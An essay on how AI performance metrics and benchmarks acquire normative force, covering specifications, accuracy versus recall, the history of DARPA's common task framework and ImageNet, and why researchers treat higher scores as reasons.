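# The normative force of AI metrics: how performance scores shape what AI researchers count as success

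## What is an AI metric, and what is its normative force?

An AI metric is a rule that turns an AI system's outputs into a number, which people take as a measure of how well the system does its job. Examples include the share of test questions a chatbot answers correctly and the percentage of words a speech recogniser gets wrong. Researchers use these numbers to compare systems and to make other decisions, such as which papers to publish and which problems to work on next. A metric has normative force to the extent that people treat it as a reason for judging, choosing or acting.

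The word "normative" comes from philosophy, where it refers to how things ought to be rather than how they are. A body temperature of 39°C is a fact, but it becomes a reason to stay in bed only when someone compares it with a standard of health. Likewise, a score of 90% counts for or against something only relative to a standard.

### The basic terms

A specification states what a system should do, so that people can judge whether the system is right or wrong. "Sort these names alphabetically" is a specification, and anyone can check a list against it. Computer scientists use the word loosely. *The Specification of 'Specification'* (Partridge and Galton, 1995) catalogued its meanings and found no agreed meaning that survives close scrutiny. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2021) uses it for a system's whole technical description, including its sensors and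 the mathematical goal it pursues. The narrow sense is the useful one for metrics because it includes the idea that a system can get something wrong.

According to *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021), a metric involves two steps. The evaluator counts each output as a success or a failure, then summarises the counts over all the test cases as a single score. There are many ways to do this. *A critical analysis of metrics used for measuring progress in artificial intelligence* (Blagec, Dorffner and colleagues, 2020) found 812 names for metrics in the results of 3,867 papers and reduced them to 187 distinct metrics. The F1 score alone had 63 different names.

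A benchmark consists of a task, a test dataset, a metric and a research community that uses them to compare systems. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, summarises the method as splitting the data into a training set and a test set, allowing anything on the training set, ranking the models on the test set and letting their builders compete. Without the split, a system that had only memorised its training examples would look perfect. The practice comes from the common task framework, which took hold in the 1980s and organises research around shared data and a neutral scorer.

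A leaderboard is a public ranking of systems by benchmark score. In AI papers, "state of the art" usually means the best score so far on one benchmark, under one metric, although the phrase sounds like a description of a whole technology.

These terms rest on a broader notion, evaluation. *Benchmarking Culture* (Recht, 2026) defines evaluation as measuring the difference between the articulated expectations of a system and its actual performance, a definition that Recht and Deb Raji adapted from Peter Rossi's writing on judging social programmes. Someone must therefore state their expectations before measuring can start. Recht thinks the rest follows almost automatically. People who want an evaluation to be legible and fair to everyone will make it quantitative. If they also want it to cover many situations, they will test many cases and report the average. Once they announce the metric,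 everyone begins to optimise it. This is a sketch from a conference talk, and its second step does not hold everywhere (tax software, discussed below, is an exception). But it describes machine learning well, and Recht thinks that field has no foundation beyond evaluation.

### Two systems, one set of images

Suppose a hospital tests two systems on 1,000 images of skin, of which 50 show cancer. System A labels every image benign. System B finds 45 of the cancers and wrongly flags 95 benign images.

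| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, of 50 | 0 | 45 |
| Benign images wrongly flagged, of 950 | 0 | 95 |
| Errors in total | 50 | 100 |
| Accuracy (share of all images labelled correctly) | 95% | 90% |
| Recall (share of the cancers found) | 0% | 90% |
| Precision (share of the alarms that are right) | undefined | 32% |

System A scores best on accuracy, but it would have scored just as well without the images. Blagec and colleagues describe the same problem, usually called the accuracy paradox. If 95% of cases belong to one class, a system that always guesses that class is 95% accurate.

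Recall is not simply the better metric, because it ignores false alarms. A third system that flagged all 1,000 images would reach a recall of 100% while raising 950 false alarms. The two metrics both give correct scores, but they count different errors.

The choice between A and B depends on how bad a missed cancer is compared with a false alarm. If one missed cancer counts as much as *c* false alarms, System A's errors add up to 50*c* and System B's to 5*c* + 95, so B is better when *c* is above about 2.1. Ranking by accuracy sets *c* at 1. Most people would set it far higher and prefer B, based on what they know about untreated cancer and needless biopsies, knowledge that the thousand images don't provide. Ten thousand more images would make the error rates more precise, but they would not show what *c* should be, so they could not settle which metric to use.

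Some metrics make this judgement adjustable. The F-measure combines precision and recall, and its parameter, beta, sets how much recall counts relative to precision. The common setting, F1, weights them equally and gives System B about 0.47. In the results that Blagec and colleagues collected, a beta other than 1 appeared only once. Their figures also suggest that researchers seldom report two metrics together, where a reader might notice the disagreement. Of 2,298 benchmark datasets, 77.2% had results on only one metric, and among those that used accuracy the share was 83.1%. The data end in mid-2020 and depend on what annotators had entered in a public repository, so some papers may have reported more metrics than were counted.

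Even a single metric involves choices of this sort. Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and Greer (2022) point out that benchmarks weight every test item equally, whatever its difficulty, so missing an obvious melanoma lowers System B's recall by two percentage points, the same as missing a barely visible one.

### When system and standard disagree

If the data cannot determine which metric to use, a statement of what the system is for might. Raymond Turner, a philosopher of computer science, explains what such a statement does in *Computational Intention* (Turner 2020). His example is the greatest common divisor of two numbers, the largest number that divides both (for 12 and 18 it is 6). The definition alone is mathematics and does not require anyone to do anything. It becomes a specification when someone gives it what Turner calls normative governance over a program. The program is then correct only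 if, for every pair of inputs *x* and *y*, the output *z* is their greatest common divisor.

Suppose a person finds the same program on a piece of paper, runs it on a few inputs and guesses that it computes greatest common divisors. The logical condition is the same, but the definition is now a theory of the program. If an output doesn't fit the definition, the finder revises the guess, whereas an engineer using the definition as a specification would repair the program. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* cites an everyday example from Turner's earlier work. A customer whose computer falls short of its specification wants a computer that meets it, and would not be satisfied with a corrected specification.

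The standard has to come from outside the artefact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that if a device's function were whatever it actually does, no device could malfunction. System A, for example, flawlessly implements the instruction "label every image benign", and it is a failure only because the hospital uses it for a different purpose.

Rapaport (2019), in *Syntax, Semantics, and Computer Programs*, replies to Turner that programs need not have purposes. That may be right about what programs are, but anyone who calls a program faulty still needs a standard to judge it against. Turner treats his account as an idealisation. Real specifications are often vague, and engineers reach them through interviews and focus groups, which at first yield only a theory of what the client wants. The theory can be wrong, and the engineers revise it. Once it has settled, they begin to treat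 it as the rule for the system. Turner uses Wittgenstein's phrase to describe this change, saying that the empirical proposition has been "hardened into a rule".

This scheme is hard to apply to machine learning, because the people who build the systems can rarely write the specification down. *Feature Interactions on Steroids* (Kästner, Kang and Apel, 2021) compares software that computes taxes with software that writes captions for photographs. A single wrong tax return for valid inputs is a bug. Getting 98% of taxpayers right would not make the program acceptable, so Recht's step from many cases to an average does not apply to it. In the captioning contest that the paper discusses, the organisers supplied examples of good captions but no formal account of what makes a caption good, and in the end human judges rated the entries. The builders turned to machine learning because they lacked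 such an account. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) likewise observes that people use deep learning to recognise cats and translate English into Hindi because they cannot capture these tasks mathematically.

Without a full specification, a single wrong output no longer shows that a system is faulty. Engineers expect some errors from a learned system, and Kästner and colleagues remark that they might be happy with 30% correct answers on a hard problem, while on another problem 99% is acceptable but not great. Engineers therefore ask how often a system is right, rather than whether it works, and use a metric to measure this.

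It is easy to exaggerate the contrast with ordinary software. Kästner and colleagues concede that most software specifications are informal, partial or unwritten, though in principle engineers could supply one on demand. Learned systems can have partial specifications too. *Deep Learning & Software Engineering* (2020) accepts that a complete one is out of reach and recommends stating necessary conditions instead. For the skin images, one such condition might be that turning a photograph upside down should not change the diagnosis. Language models raise a further difficulty, because users state most tasks in ordinary language. *Specifications* (2024) separates a statement specification, which describes what a task should accomplish, from a solution specification, which provides what someone needs to check an answer, and finds that both are ambiguous for most language-model tasks. For example,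 "Summarise this contract well" leaves open both what to include and how to tell whether the summary is good.

A benchmark defines a task by examples. Raji and colleagues draw on a distinction between defining a task by a description and defining it by a dataset, a list of inputs paired with acceptable outputs, and observe that machine learning tends to use datasets. Researchers who try to prove properties of neural networks do something similar when they certify that a network behaves properly on inputs close to known examples. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (2022) calls this "data-as-specification". The paper criticises the practice for leaving all other inputs uncertified, but explains that it persists because writing a proper specification by hand is no easier than programming the solution.

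Turner's hardening also happens with benchmarks. A set of labelled skin images starts out as a sample of what some dermatologists thought, and a theory of good diagnosis built on it could be mistaken. Once a community ranks systems by those labels, a mismatch counts against the system. Turner's engineers harden their theory only after the client has agreed to it, but a benchmark can become the rule because it was available and other people were using it. Sometimes the specification is incomplete because standards or consensus are lacking, which Dobbe and colleagues call normative indeterminacy, and whoever writes the test then partly decides what the right answer is.

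### What a score governs

A score can govern three different things, and a good argument for its authority over one may not support its authority over the others.

The first is the verdict on a system. System B finds more of the cancers than System A, so it ranks higher on recall. A verdict like this requires only the outputs, the labels and the rule.

A score may also govern what a researcher chooses to work on. Raji and colleagues quote the computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff's complaint about a widely used public collection of datasets, including one on irises and one on mushrooms. She wrote that legions of researchers had chased the best classifier for these, with no visible effect on botany or mycology. She doubts that this was a good use of anyone's time, even if the winning iris classifier really was the best at sorting irises.

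The third thing is a field's idea of success, meaning what its members would point to if asked whether they were making progress. Recht gives the example of AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. He writes that people declared protein folding solved because AlphaFold did very well in a competition. That conclusion may well have been justified, but the competition score could not justify it alone. It also depended on the premise that doing well in the competition amounts to what biologists meant by solving the problem. Whether a test measures the quality it is named for is a question of construct validity, which hardly arises when the test is used only to rank entrants.

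Recht doubts that leaderboards will keep this third role, because chatbots and coding agents are now consumer products and he expects people to judge them by experience and by what they will pay for. Companies still announce benchmark results. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Culture* (2026) argues that the benchmarks companies choose to highlight serve less as standard measuring tools than as flexible ways to tell a story with market position in mind. Many are presented as broad tests of knowledge or reasoning but cover mostly science and mathematics. If this is right, a score can still shape what people count as progress even after it has lost much of its value as a verdict.

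### Correctness and reasons to care

A benchmark has standards of correctness in the same weak sense that any game does. Moving a bishop along a row is wrong in chess, whether or not anyone present cares about the game. Similarly, given the labels and the metric, System B has a recall of 90%, and even someone who thinks the benchmark is pointless must agree. But the benchmark's rules do not establish whether anyone has a reason to want higher recall.

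Philosophers disagree about how much normative force standards of the first kind have. Woods (2018), in *The Authority of Formality*, thinks other philosophers take them too lightly. His examples are etiquette, law, honour and the rules of games. None of these provides reasons intrinsically, in the way many people suppose morality does. But people collectively treat them as important for assessing one another and as justifying sanctions against those who break them, and Woods thinks this role in practical life explains a distinctive kind of reason for action. If his account applies to AI, a researcher has a real reason to care about a leaderboard with a badly chosen metric as long as her colleagues judge work by it, though that reason would fade if they stopped.

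It also leaves open what she should do. McPherson (2017), in *Authoritatively Normative Concepts*, uses the activity of choosing non-arbitrarily to explain the "ought" that carries real authority over action. That activity has its own norms, which a person must follow to be doing it at all. Critics of such theories often ask why anyone should take part in that activity rather than a similar one with different norms. McPherson believes he can answer them. Nobody could answer the same question about a benchmark by citing its rules, because a researcher can always ask why she should do the task scored by accuracy rather than a similar one scored by recall on the same images.

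Suppose a doctoral student works on the skin images in a field that ranks by accuracy. She has a reason of Woods's sort to raise accuracy, because reviewers will look at it. The patients give her another reason, to find more of the cancers even if accuracy falls somewhat. She would use McPherson's "ought" to ask which reason should prevail. That question may have no single answer. *The Fragmentation of Authoritative Normativity* (McPherson and Plunkett, 2024) examines, but does not endorse, the idea that there are several equally good notions of authority whose demands can conflict.

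## How did AI come to judge its work by scores?

For about thirty years after AI took its name in 1956, researchers won funding and standing through ideas, demonstrations and reputation, and they had no common test of whose approach was better. From the late 1980s, the field came to judge work by scores, first in speech recognition, because an American military funder wanted proof that its money was producing results.

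### Rival programmes

Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, trace this change through 45 interviews with people from universities, companies and government, along with archives and a count of published papers. In their account, AI's founders all wanted to build machines that think but could not agree on what would count as progress. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon wanted programs that solve problems the way people do. John McCarthy relied on consistent formal logic, while Marvin Minsky expected intelligence to emerge from many small modules working together. The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt built networks loosely modelled on brain cells.

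A program could therefore succeed by one camp's standard and fail by another's. Minsky said of McCarthy's work, "If he wins it will be nice, but he can't." Comparing programs to the human mind was a poor way to settle such disagreements, because nobody understood the mind well enough to say which program resembled it.

Experiments did not settle the matter either. Computers were so weak that researchers demonstrated their ideas on puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, or in simulated worlds made of blocks. Success on these rarely carried over to larger problems, because the number of possibilities grows very quickly with a problem's size. Koch and Peterson argue that hype took the place of conclusive results. In 1957, for example, Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years.

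The main funder, the US Defense Department's research agency (now called DARPA), did little to discourage this. It followed the motto of its early computing director J. C. R. Licklider, "Fund people, not projects!" In 1963 it gave MIT $2.2 million, much of which went to Minsky. It made similar grants to a few elite universities every year after that, with few conditions.

Some researchers did share a test in this period. *AI as a Sport* (Orr and Kang, 2024) describes how two engineers at Bell Labs, Highleyman and Kamentsky, asked 50 people to write out the alphabet and the ten digits, then put the 1,800 characters on punch cards. Other laboratories wanted copies, and in 1963 Highleyman offered to send them to anyone who paid for copying and shipping. He called the cards an "unintended, incomplete, yet interesting, available and temporary standard".

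Tests on the cards showed how unreliable a laboratory's own figures could be. Bledsoe and Browning had reported that their method recognised 78.4% of hand-printed characters. Highleyman and Kamentsky tried the method on their own data and got 19.6%. Bledsoe later used the same cards to train his program on 40 of the writers and test it on the other ten, which Orr and Kang think was probably the first documented split into training and test data.

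The computer scientist Moritz Hardt, of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, likewise dates the first benchmarks to the late 1950s. He thinks they saw some use in the 1960s, were dormant through the 1970s and became popular in the late 1980s. Koch and Peterson's description of benchmarking as a new system of the 1980s therefore needs qualifying. The technique was about thirty years old by then, but it had carried little authority. No one's grant had depended on results from Highleyman's cards, and researchers in pattern recognition had seldom used percentages as their main evidence, because data and methods varied too much between laboratories for the figures to be comparable.

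### Why funders lost trust

John Pierce, an executive at Bell Labs, did much to discredit early research on language and speech. He chaired the committee that wrote the 1966 ALPAC report, which gave the US National Academy of Sciences a pessimistic assessment of machine translation. Three years later he attacked speech recognition in a far harsher letter to an acoustics journal. He compared the field's appeal to that of schemes for turning water into gasoline, and accused its researchers of behaving like "mad inventors or untrustworthy engineers".

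Pierce objected that the systems performed poorly and that the work, whether it succeeded or failed, gave nobody any "simple, clear, sure knowledge". Koch and Peterson write that his criticism largely ended American funding for computational linguistics until 1986, apart from one more DARPA speech programme in the early 1970s. Other parts of AI also lost funding in the early 1970s, although DARPA protected its favoured laboratories from the worst of the cuts.

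Funding for AI returned in the 1980s, when a Japanese plan to build computers for AI alarmed Washington and DARPA committed $1 billion in response. DARPA still had no good way to judge the research it funded. According to a DARPA-commissioned history cited by Koch and Peterson, the programme managers lacked the expertise to assess the work, and grantees avoided embarrassing one another in front of them. The managers went by "atmosphere, body language, perspiration, and nervousness".

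Meanwhile, companies were selling expert systems, programs that draw conclusions from facts and if-then rules supplied by human specialists. These worked on narrow tasks, such as deciding which loans a bank customer could have, but failed on broader ones because people had to enter every piece of knowledge by hand. One medical system diagnosed a man with a disease of the female reproductive system because nobody had entered the fact that men don't get such diseases. When the products disappointed and cheap personal computers undercut them, start-ups closed and the easy grants disappeared.

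### The common task framework

Koch and Peterson credit the new approach to Allen Sears, a DARPA manager who had only a small budget for speech recognition in 1985 and wanted to measure what it bought. His colleague Charles Wayne, who had come from the National Security Agency, organised the first competition in 1987. Orr and Kang credit Wayne with the whole framework and date the return of funding to 1986. Both accounts agree that Wayne made the approach work. He enlisted the National Bureau of Standards (renamed the National Institute of Standards and Technology, or NIST, in 1988) to prepare data and act as a neutral scorer.

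The linguist Mark Liberman, who has written several histories of the programme, defines a common task in *From Human Language Technology to Human Language Science* (2016) as a fixed scoring method combined with shared training data, open to any team that wants to compare its method with the others. In practice, a round had several steps, each of which removed a difficulty for the funder.

DARPA began by choosing a problem it cared about and reducing it to a task that laboratories could attempt and evaluators could score. Under the older grants, a small circle of researchers had largely set the agenda. Edward Feigenbaum, the pioneer of expert systems, recalled that DARPA staff found his group's attempts to justify its work on military grounds so silly that the staff wrote their own justification. With a common task, DARPA decided in advance what it was paying for.

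Every team then received the same training data. If one system did better than another, the funder could attribute the difference to the method rather than to one laboratory's clearer recordings. Newcomers also avoided the cost of collecting their own speech data.

The scorer withheld a test set, so a team could not succeed with a rehearsed demonstration or a program that had memorised its examples. Withholding the test set was the most direct answer to Pierce. According to a talk abstract from the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS, 2011), DARPA's formal evaluations began as "an attempt to ensure against fraud".

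Next, a fixed formula scored each system's output. A manager who could not follow the technical papers could read the ranking instead of checking whether the speakers looked nervous.

Finally, the teams compared results. Koch and Peterson write that the winner was to receive the grant, but every team had to share how its system worked, so the funder learned from the losers too. Repeating the exercise regularly let DARPA plot the error rate over time and show its superiors that it was falling. *Datasets*, a textbook chapter on machine-learning data, quotes the speech researcher Kenneth Church, who thought that funding could start because the project was "glamour-and-deceit-proof" and continue because sponsors could see progress.

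The best-known data from the programme is TIMIT, named after Texas Instruments and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It contains about five hours of speech from 630 people, who each read ten sentences, such as "Don't ask me to carry an oily rag like that." NIST released a prototype on CD-ROM in December 1988 and an improved version, divided into training and test portions, in October 1990. Most of the speakers worked for Texas Instruments, 70% were men and 578 of the 630 were white, so a low error rate on TIMIT was good evidence of how well a system recognised the speech of a rather narrow group of Americans.

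### Counting wrong words

The usual metric for speech recognition is the word error rate. The scorer lines up the system's transcript with a correct one and counts the smallest number of changes needed to turn one into the other:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

Here *S*, *D* and *I* are the numbers of words substituted, deleted and inserted, and *N* is the number of words in the correct transcript. If the speaker says "Jane may earn more money by working hard" and the system writes "Jane may urn money by working very hard", it has substituted "urn" for "earn", deleted "more" and inserted "very", so the rate is 3/8, or 37.5%. The rate can exceed 100% if the system inserts enough words.

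The formula gives every word the same weight, so dropping "not", which reverses a sentence's meaning, counts the same as dropping "the". Koch and Peterson report that people acknowledged at the time how crude the measure was. DARPA accepted this because it mainly needed a rule that treated all the teams alike and that nobody could dispute afterward.

Many researchers disliked it anyway. One complained, in a remark repeated in several of these histories, that it was like being in first grade again. But the scores were also useful to researchers, because an engineer could change one part of a system, run the scorer and see at once whether the change had helped. Church recalled that researchers who had objected to two tests a year began to test themselves every hour. Orr and Kang add that some laboratories joined in without any DARPA funding, so for them, at least, the score had become a reason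 to act.

### The 1987 contest and the winter

Wayne's first competition had two entrants. Raj Reddy's team at Carnegie Mellon University entered a system built from hand-written rules, and the company BBN Technologies entered a hidden Markov model, a statistical method that learns from recordings how likely different sounds and words are to follow one another. Theory-minded linguists had dismissed such models as "dumb engineering". According to Koch and Peterson, the statistical system won narrowly, to everyone's surprise, and the next year, with five more teams invited, it beat the rule-based system decisively.

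The result made accuracy a stronger defence of a method. BBN's model offered no insight into how people understand speech, which would have been a serious objection in the earlier decades. That objection now mattered much less because the model got more words right.

John Pavlus interprets these events very differently in his introduction to *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), an interview with Hardt in Quanta Magazine. He writes that leading AI systems failed to beat "dumb" statistical methods on the 1987 benchmark, and that this poor performance helped usher in an AI winter. By his account, interest waned and funding dried up for 25 years, until ImageNet reversed the trend in 2012.

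Pavlus cites Koch and Peterson on the benchmark and is right about who won, but their history does not support the rest of his account. They blame the winter on the failure of expert systems, years of exaggerated promises and changes in the computer market, and describe the benchmark as DARPA's response to a collapse already under way. *Datasets* gives the same order of events, with Wayne proposing stricter evaluation as a way around a funding winter in the mid-1980s. The benchmark then brought money back to speech recognition.

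The second AI winter is usually dated from 1987 to 1993, so the claimed length is wrong too. Koch and Peterson call the 25 years up to 2012 the benchmarking era and describe it as "incredibly productive". Researchers in that period developed decision trees, support vector machines and Bayesian networks, which millions of people still use. Neural networks did go through lean years around 2000, which may be why the whole period can look like a winter to deep learning researchers. The narrower claim that the contest helped end the dominance of hand-written rules would be easier to defend.

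The favourable story also calls for some caution, since much of it comes from people who took part. Liberman and Wayne later wrote their own history of DARPA's language programmes. According to a summary from AAAI, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, they credit the common task method, but also strong funding over many years, growing collections of data and faster computers. No laboratory received the money and the data without the scores, so it is hard to say how much the scores contributed.

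### From speech to images

The format spread to other fields, sometimes without all its parts. In 1992, DARPA and NIST founded the Text Retrieval Conference, which gave researchers working on document search shared collections and tasks. Elsewhere, benchmarks developed without a sponsor. David Aha, a doctoral student at the University of California, Irvine, began collecting datasets and in 1987 put them online for anyone to download. Pat Langley, who edited the field's first journal, recalled that researchers adopted them quickly because they were easy to use and allowed comparison with earlier results.

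Researchers made MNIST, a set of 70,000 images of handwritten digits, by reworking older NIST data. One of them, Yann LeCun, kept a list of results on his personal website. In February 1999 the error rates on it ranged from 12% for a simple linear classifier to 0.7% for the best neural network. Researchers were now using scores to persuade one another. Anyone could download the test images, so they were no longer kept hidden, which was the safeguard that had mattered most to a suspicious funder.

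Companies took up the idea in the following decade. In 2006 Netflix offered $1 million to anyone who could improve the accuracy of its film recommendations by 10%. It kept about three million ratings secret, using half for a public leaderboard and half to pick the winner. A team reached the target in 2009 by combining 104 algorithms, but Netflix never used the full solution. Its engineers thought the extra accuracy did not justify the work. Predicting star ratings had also become less important, because the company had started streaming films and could see what people actually watched.

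The ImageNet contest had more lasting effects. ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs that its creators gathered from search engines and photo-sharing sites. About 49,000 online workers in 167 countries checked the labels. From 2010 to 2017, researchers held a yearly competition on part of the collection, whose main task was to sort images into 1,000 categories, including 118 dog breeds.

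In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won the ImageNet contest with an error rate more than ten percentage points below that of any rival. Its design was close to that of a network LeCun had built in 1989, and the difference was mostly size. Training on graphics processors, chips originally made for video games, allowed AlexNet to have 60 million adjustable parameters, compared with about 10,000 in the earlier network. Neural networks had been out of favour because they were slow and difficult to train, and critics could point out that nothing guaranteed training would find the best solution. AlexNet did not answer that criticism, but the field accepted it because of its score, as it had accepted BBN's model 25 years earlier despite weak theoretical support. Later work suggests that the ranking of methods on ImageNet also holds on many other datasets, which makes the field's reaction look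 more reasonable than if it had rested on a single contest.

### Three eras

Koch and Peterson divide this history into three periods: symbolic AI until the mid-1980s, benchmarking from 1987 to 2011, and deep learning from 2012 to 2021, when their study ends. They distinguish two ways for a science to judge its work. In "organic" evaluation, researchers gradually reach agreement through peer review, citation and use, weighing many qualities at once. In "formal" evaluation, a central test measures one quality or a few. They claim that AI never developed good organic evaluation and adopted formal evaluation instead.

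Scores replaced other standards more slowly than the 1987 contest might suggest. In the middle period, Langley's journal asked for theoretical and psychological evaluation as well as experiments. Papers often plotted accuracy against the number of training examples, which favored methods that learned from little data. Under mathematical theories of learning, simplicity and economy also counted in a method's favor. A high score could get researchers to consider an unfashionable method, but other qualities mattered too. Koch and Peterson argue that these other standards lost much of their influence after 2012, because the largest networks were hard to understand and theory did little to explain why they worked.

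To check the pattern, they searched 90,000 papers from 14 leading AI venues, published between 1993 and 2018, for keywords from five families of methods. They then used a statistical model to estimate how quickly papers on each family were appearing and when that rate changed. Work on neural networks rose sharply in 2013. Work on the other methods stayed roughly level, so their share of the rapidly growing field shrank.

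This is good evidence that the field narrowed, and when, but weaker evidence that benchmarks were the reason. Cheap graphics processors and very large datasets became available in the same years, and Koch and Peterson give both a large role. Their count also begins six years after the first DARPA contest, so the only evidence for the earlier turn from rules to statistics comes from interviews and documents.

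A later version of the study, *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, puts more weight on how benchmarks and neural networks reinforced each other, a relationship it calls a symbiosis. Large neural networks did well on benchmarks, which rewarded accuracy. The networks were also opaque, which made them harder to judge in any other way, so researchers relied on benchmarks even more. This account fits the timing better than one in which the 1987 contest led directly to deep learning, because it explains why scores were prominent for decades before they crowded out other standards.

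### Language suites and human exams

Once a single language model could attempt many tasks, researchers responded with suites that combine several tests. GLUE, introduced in 2018, tests whether a model can recognise paraphrases and decide whether one sentence follows from another, among other tasks. Its full name, General Language Understanding Evaluation, implies that it measures something much broader than word error rate does. MMLU, which followed, has 14,042 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from the sciences to the humanities. Hardt observes that chief executives now quote their company's MMLU result to shareholders.

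OpenAI announced its model GPT-4 in March 2023 with scores from exams written for people, including admission exams for American law schools and graduate programmes. These scores could impress readers who knew nothing about AI. Orr and Kang cite a headline claiming GPT-4 had beaten 90% of humans in the "world's toughest exam". They point out that it is debatable how well such exams predict even a human student's success. When Google launched its Gemini models, it reported results on more than 50 benchmarks, claimed the best score so far on 30 of them, and said Gemini had surpassed human performance on MMLU.

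These announcements reported scores, as the common task framework had, but dropped much of what had made scores credible to DARPA. The company selling the model chose which tests to report, and its rivals had not trained on the same data. This reminds Orr and Kang of Pierce, who wrote that "to sell suckers, one uses deceit and offers glamor". DARPA had adopted scores to guard against that kind of salesmanship, but Orr and Kang think companies now use them to generate hype and attract investment.

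## Why do researchers treat a higher score as a reason?

A researcher may treat a higher score as a reason to prefer a system because it is evidence of something she wants, because other people use the same metric, because higher scores bring rewards, because people who don't know her can trust the score, or because citing it can end an argument. Some of these explain her preference without justifying it, just as an advertisement can explain why someone bought a car without giving them a good reason to buy it.

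### Evidence

In the skin-image example, System B found 45 of the 50 cancers in the test. The hospital already knows those 50 diagnoses, so it cares more about next year's patients. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) sets out when the test result is evidence about such new cases. In the paper, the empirical error is the average error on the test data, and the expected error is the average error over the whole population the data come from. The empirical error can be treated as an estimate of the expected error if three conditions hold. The test images must be independent of the system, which rules out training on them. They must also be independent draws from a single population, here the patients the hospital will actually see. And there must be enough of them. With only 50 cancers, finding 45 is compatible, at the usual 95% level of confidence, with a true recall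 anywhere from about 79% to 96%.

When these conditions hold, the score gives a reason to expect System B to find most cancers, regardless of anyone else's opinion. A hospital whose staff had never heard of leaderboards would have the same reason.

Larger conclusions need more than the score. Freiesleben and Zezulka write the general form as

M(F) ∧ A → I

where M(F) stands for the scores of a set of models F, A for some further assumptions and I for the conclusion. For example, someone who concludes from ImageNet scores that computers are getting better at image classification assumes that the gains carry over to other collections of images. She also assumes that these tasks add up to what people mean by image classification. No score on ImageNet can establish either assumption.

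Researchers often rely on a test before anyone has checked whether it ranks models the same way other tests do. CIFAR-10 is a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, such as frogs and trucks. Researchers tried out network designs on it, then scaled up the promising ones to ImageNet, and one website counted more than 15,000 papers with CIFAR-10 results. Hardt reports in an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems that researchers later compared the two tests and found that they ranked popular models in largely the same order. That is good evidence for the practice, but it came too late to explain why researchers trusted CIFAR-10 in the first place.

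### Coordination and reward

Convenience is also part of the explanation. Orr and Kang describe how a team may test its model on whatever dataset is at hand. If the paper becomes well known, later teams must use the same dataset to show that they have done better, and after enough papers the dataset looks like a rigorous standard. Other laboratories used Highleyman's punch cards even though he had warned that a proper standard should be "well thought out and certainly more complete than this data of mine".

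They had a reason to do so even if they agreed with him. Suppose 40 groups report results on an established benchmark and nobody uses a new one. A researcher values each comparison with another group at 1 point and the new benchmark's advantages as a test at 30 points. If she switches alone, she gains 30 points and loses 40, so she should stay. If everyone switched together, they would keep the comparisons and each gain 30. A researcher should stay whenever the comparisons she would lose are worth more to her than the improvement in the test.

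Her reason is real, but it depends on what the other groups do. Orr and Kang compare a benchmark to a basketball court, whose lines are the same everywhere so that a win in Toronto is comparable to a win in New Orleans. Nobody has to believe that the three-point line is in the best possible place. Changing a benchmark is harder than this comparison suggests, because researchers also want to compare their results with earlier ones. *Expanding search in the space of empirical ML* (2018) points out that researchers have no convenient way to recompute the results of existing papers on a new dataset, and that legal problems often prevent them from releasing new datasets.

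Rewards give individuals a more direct reason. Kaggle, a competition platform owned by Google, had hosted over 600 contests by December 2023. One, which had attracted 2,516 teams, offered more than $110,000 for software that detects essays written by language models. Publication and hiring matter more to most academics. Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026), in *Position: There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See*, call success on common tasks the field's "default currency of legitimacy". They give the example of the 2014 paper that introduced generative adversarial networks, in which two networks compete and one learns to produce realistic images. The paper did not claim to beat existing methods, and one reviewer thought it might not be strong enough for the conference. The conference accepted it anyway, so a record score was evidently not required in 2014.

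A winning score can bring rewards far larger than a publication. In *Data Science at the Singularity*, the Stanford statistician Donoho (2023) traces the investment in deep learning to AlexNet's victory in the 2012 ImageNet contest, after which companies hired thousands of people and spent billions of dollars developing the winning approach. Donoho argues that other designs, easier to explain and much cheaper to run, could have produced the same jump in accuracy, and that companies might have invested in one of them instead if somebody had entered it. He presents this as his opinion, and nobody can test it. But he is right that the contest compared AlexNet only with the other methods entered.

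Rewarding a higher score gives researchers a reason to raise it, but not a reason to think the higher-scoring system is better. If a sponsor paid a bonus for every paper with a picture of a frog, researchers would have a reason to include one, but no reason to think it improved the paper. This is easier to miss with benchmarks because reviewers and employers say they are rewarding quality. Some may have good evidence that the benchmark measures quality. Others may look at scores because the rest of the field does, in which case a score can bring rewards without anyone having checked what the benchmark measures.

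### Trust among strangers

The historian Theodore Porter, in *Trust in Numbers* (1995), offers a different explanation of why experts adopt numerical rules. One of his cases is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which came to justify its projects by cost-benefit analysis. *State-of-the-Art* (Campolo, 2025) retells the case: the engineers had no natural liking for such methods, but adopted them when politicians and other officials challenged their judgement, because a calculation was easier to defend than an expert's opinion.

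Campolo thinks speech recognition fits this pattern, because its researchers could not rely on their own authority to answer Pierce's attack and needed something else to point to. Computer buyers had been in a similar position in the 1960s, when a growing number of expensive machines came with claims they could not easily judge. Consultants published reports on how long each machine took on standard tasks, and buyers used these reports to justify the expense.

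Porter's account mainly explains behaviour, since experts under attack would have a motive to adopt numbers even if the numbers were poor. It also offers a justification, because an outsider who can't follow the technical work has good reason to trust a figure the researcher could not have rigged over the researcher's own assurance. But that reason concerns only honesty, and a neutral scorer can still honestly measure the wrong thing. The reason is also weaker when companies choose and report their own tests, as they now do with new models.

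### Settling disputes

The philosopher of science Strevens argues in *The Knowledge Machine* that modern science owes its success to what he calls the iron rule of explanation, which requires scientists to try to settle their arguments by empirical testing. A test between two hypotheses must be an experiment or measurement with a possible outcome that only one of them can explain, given the background assumptions that go with each.

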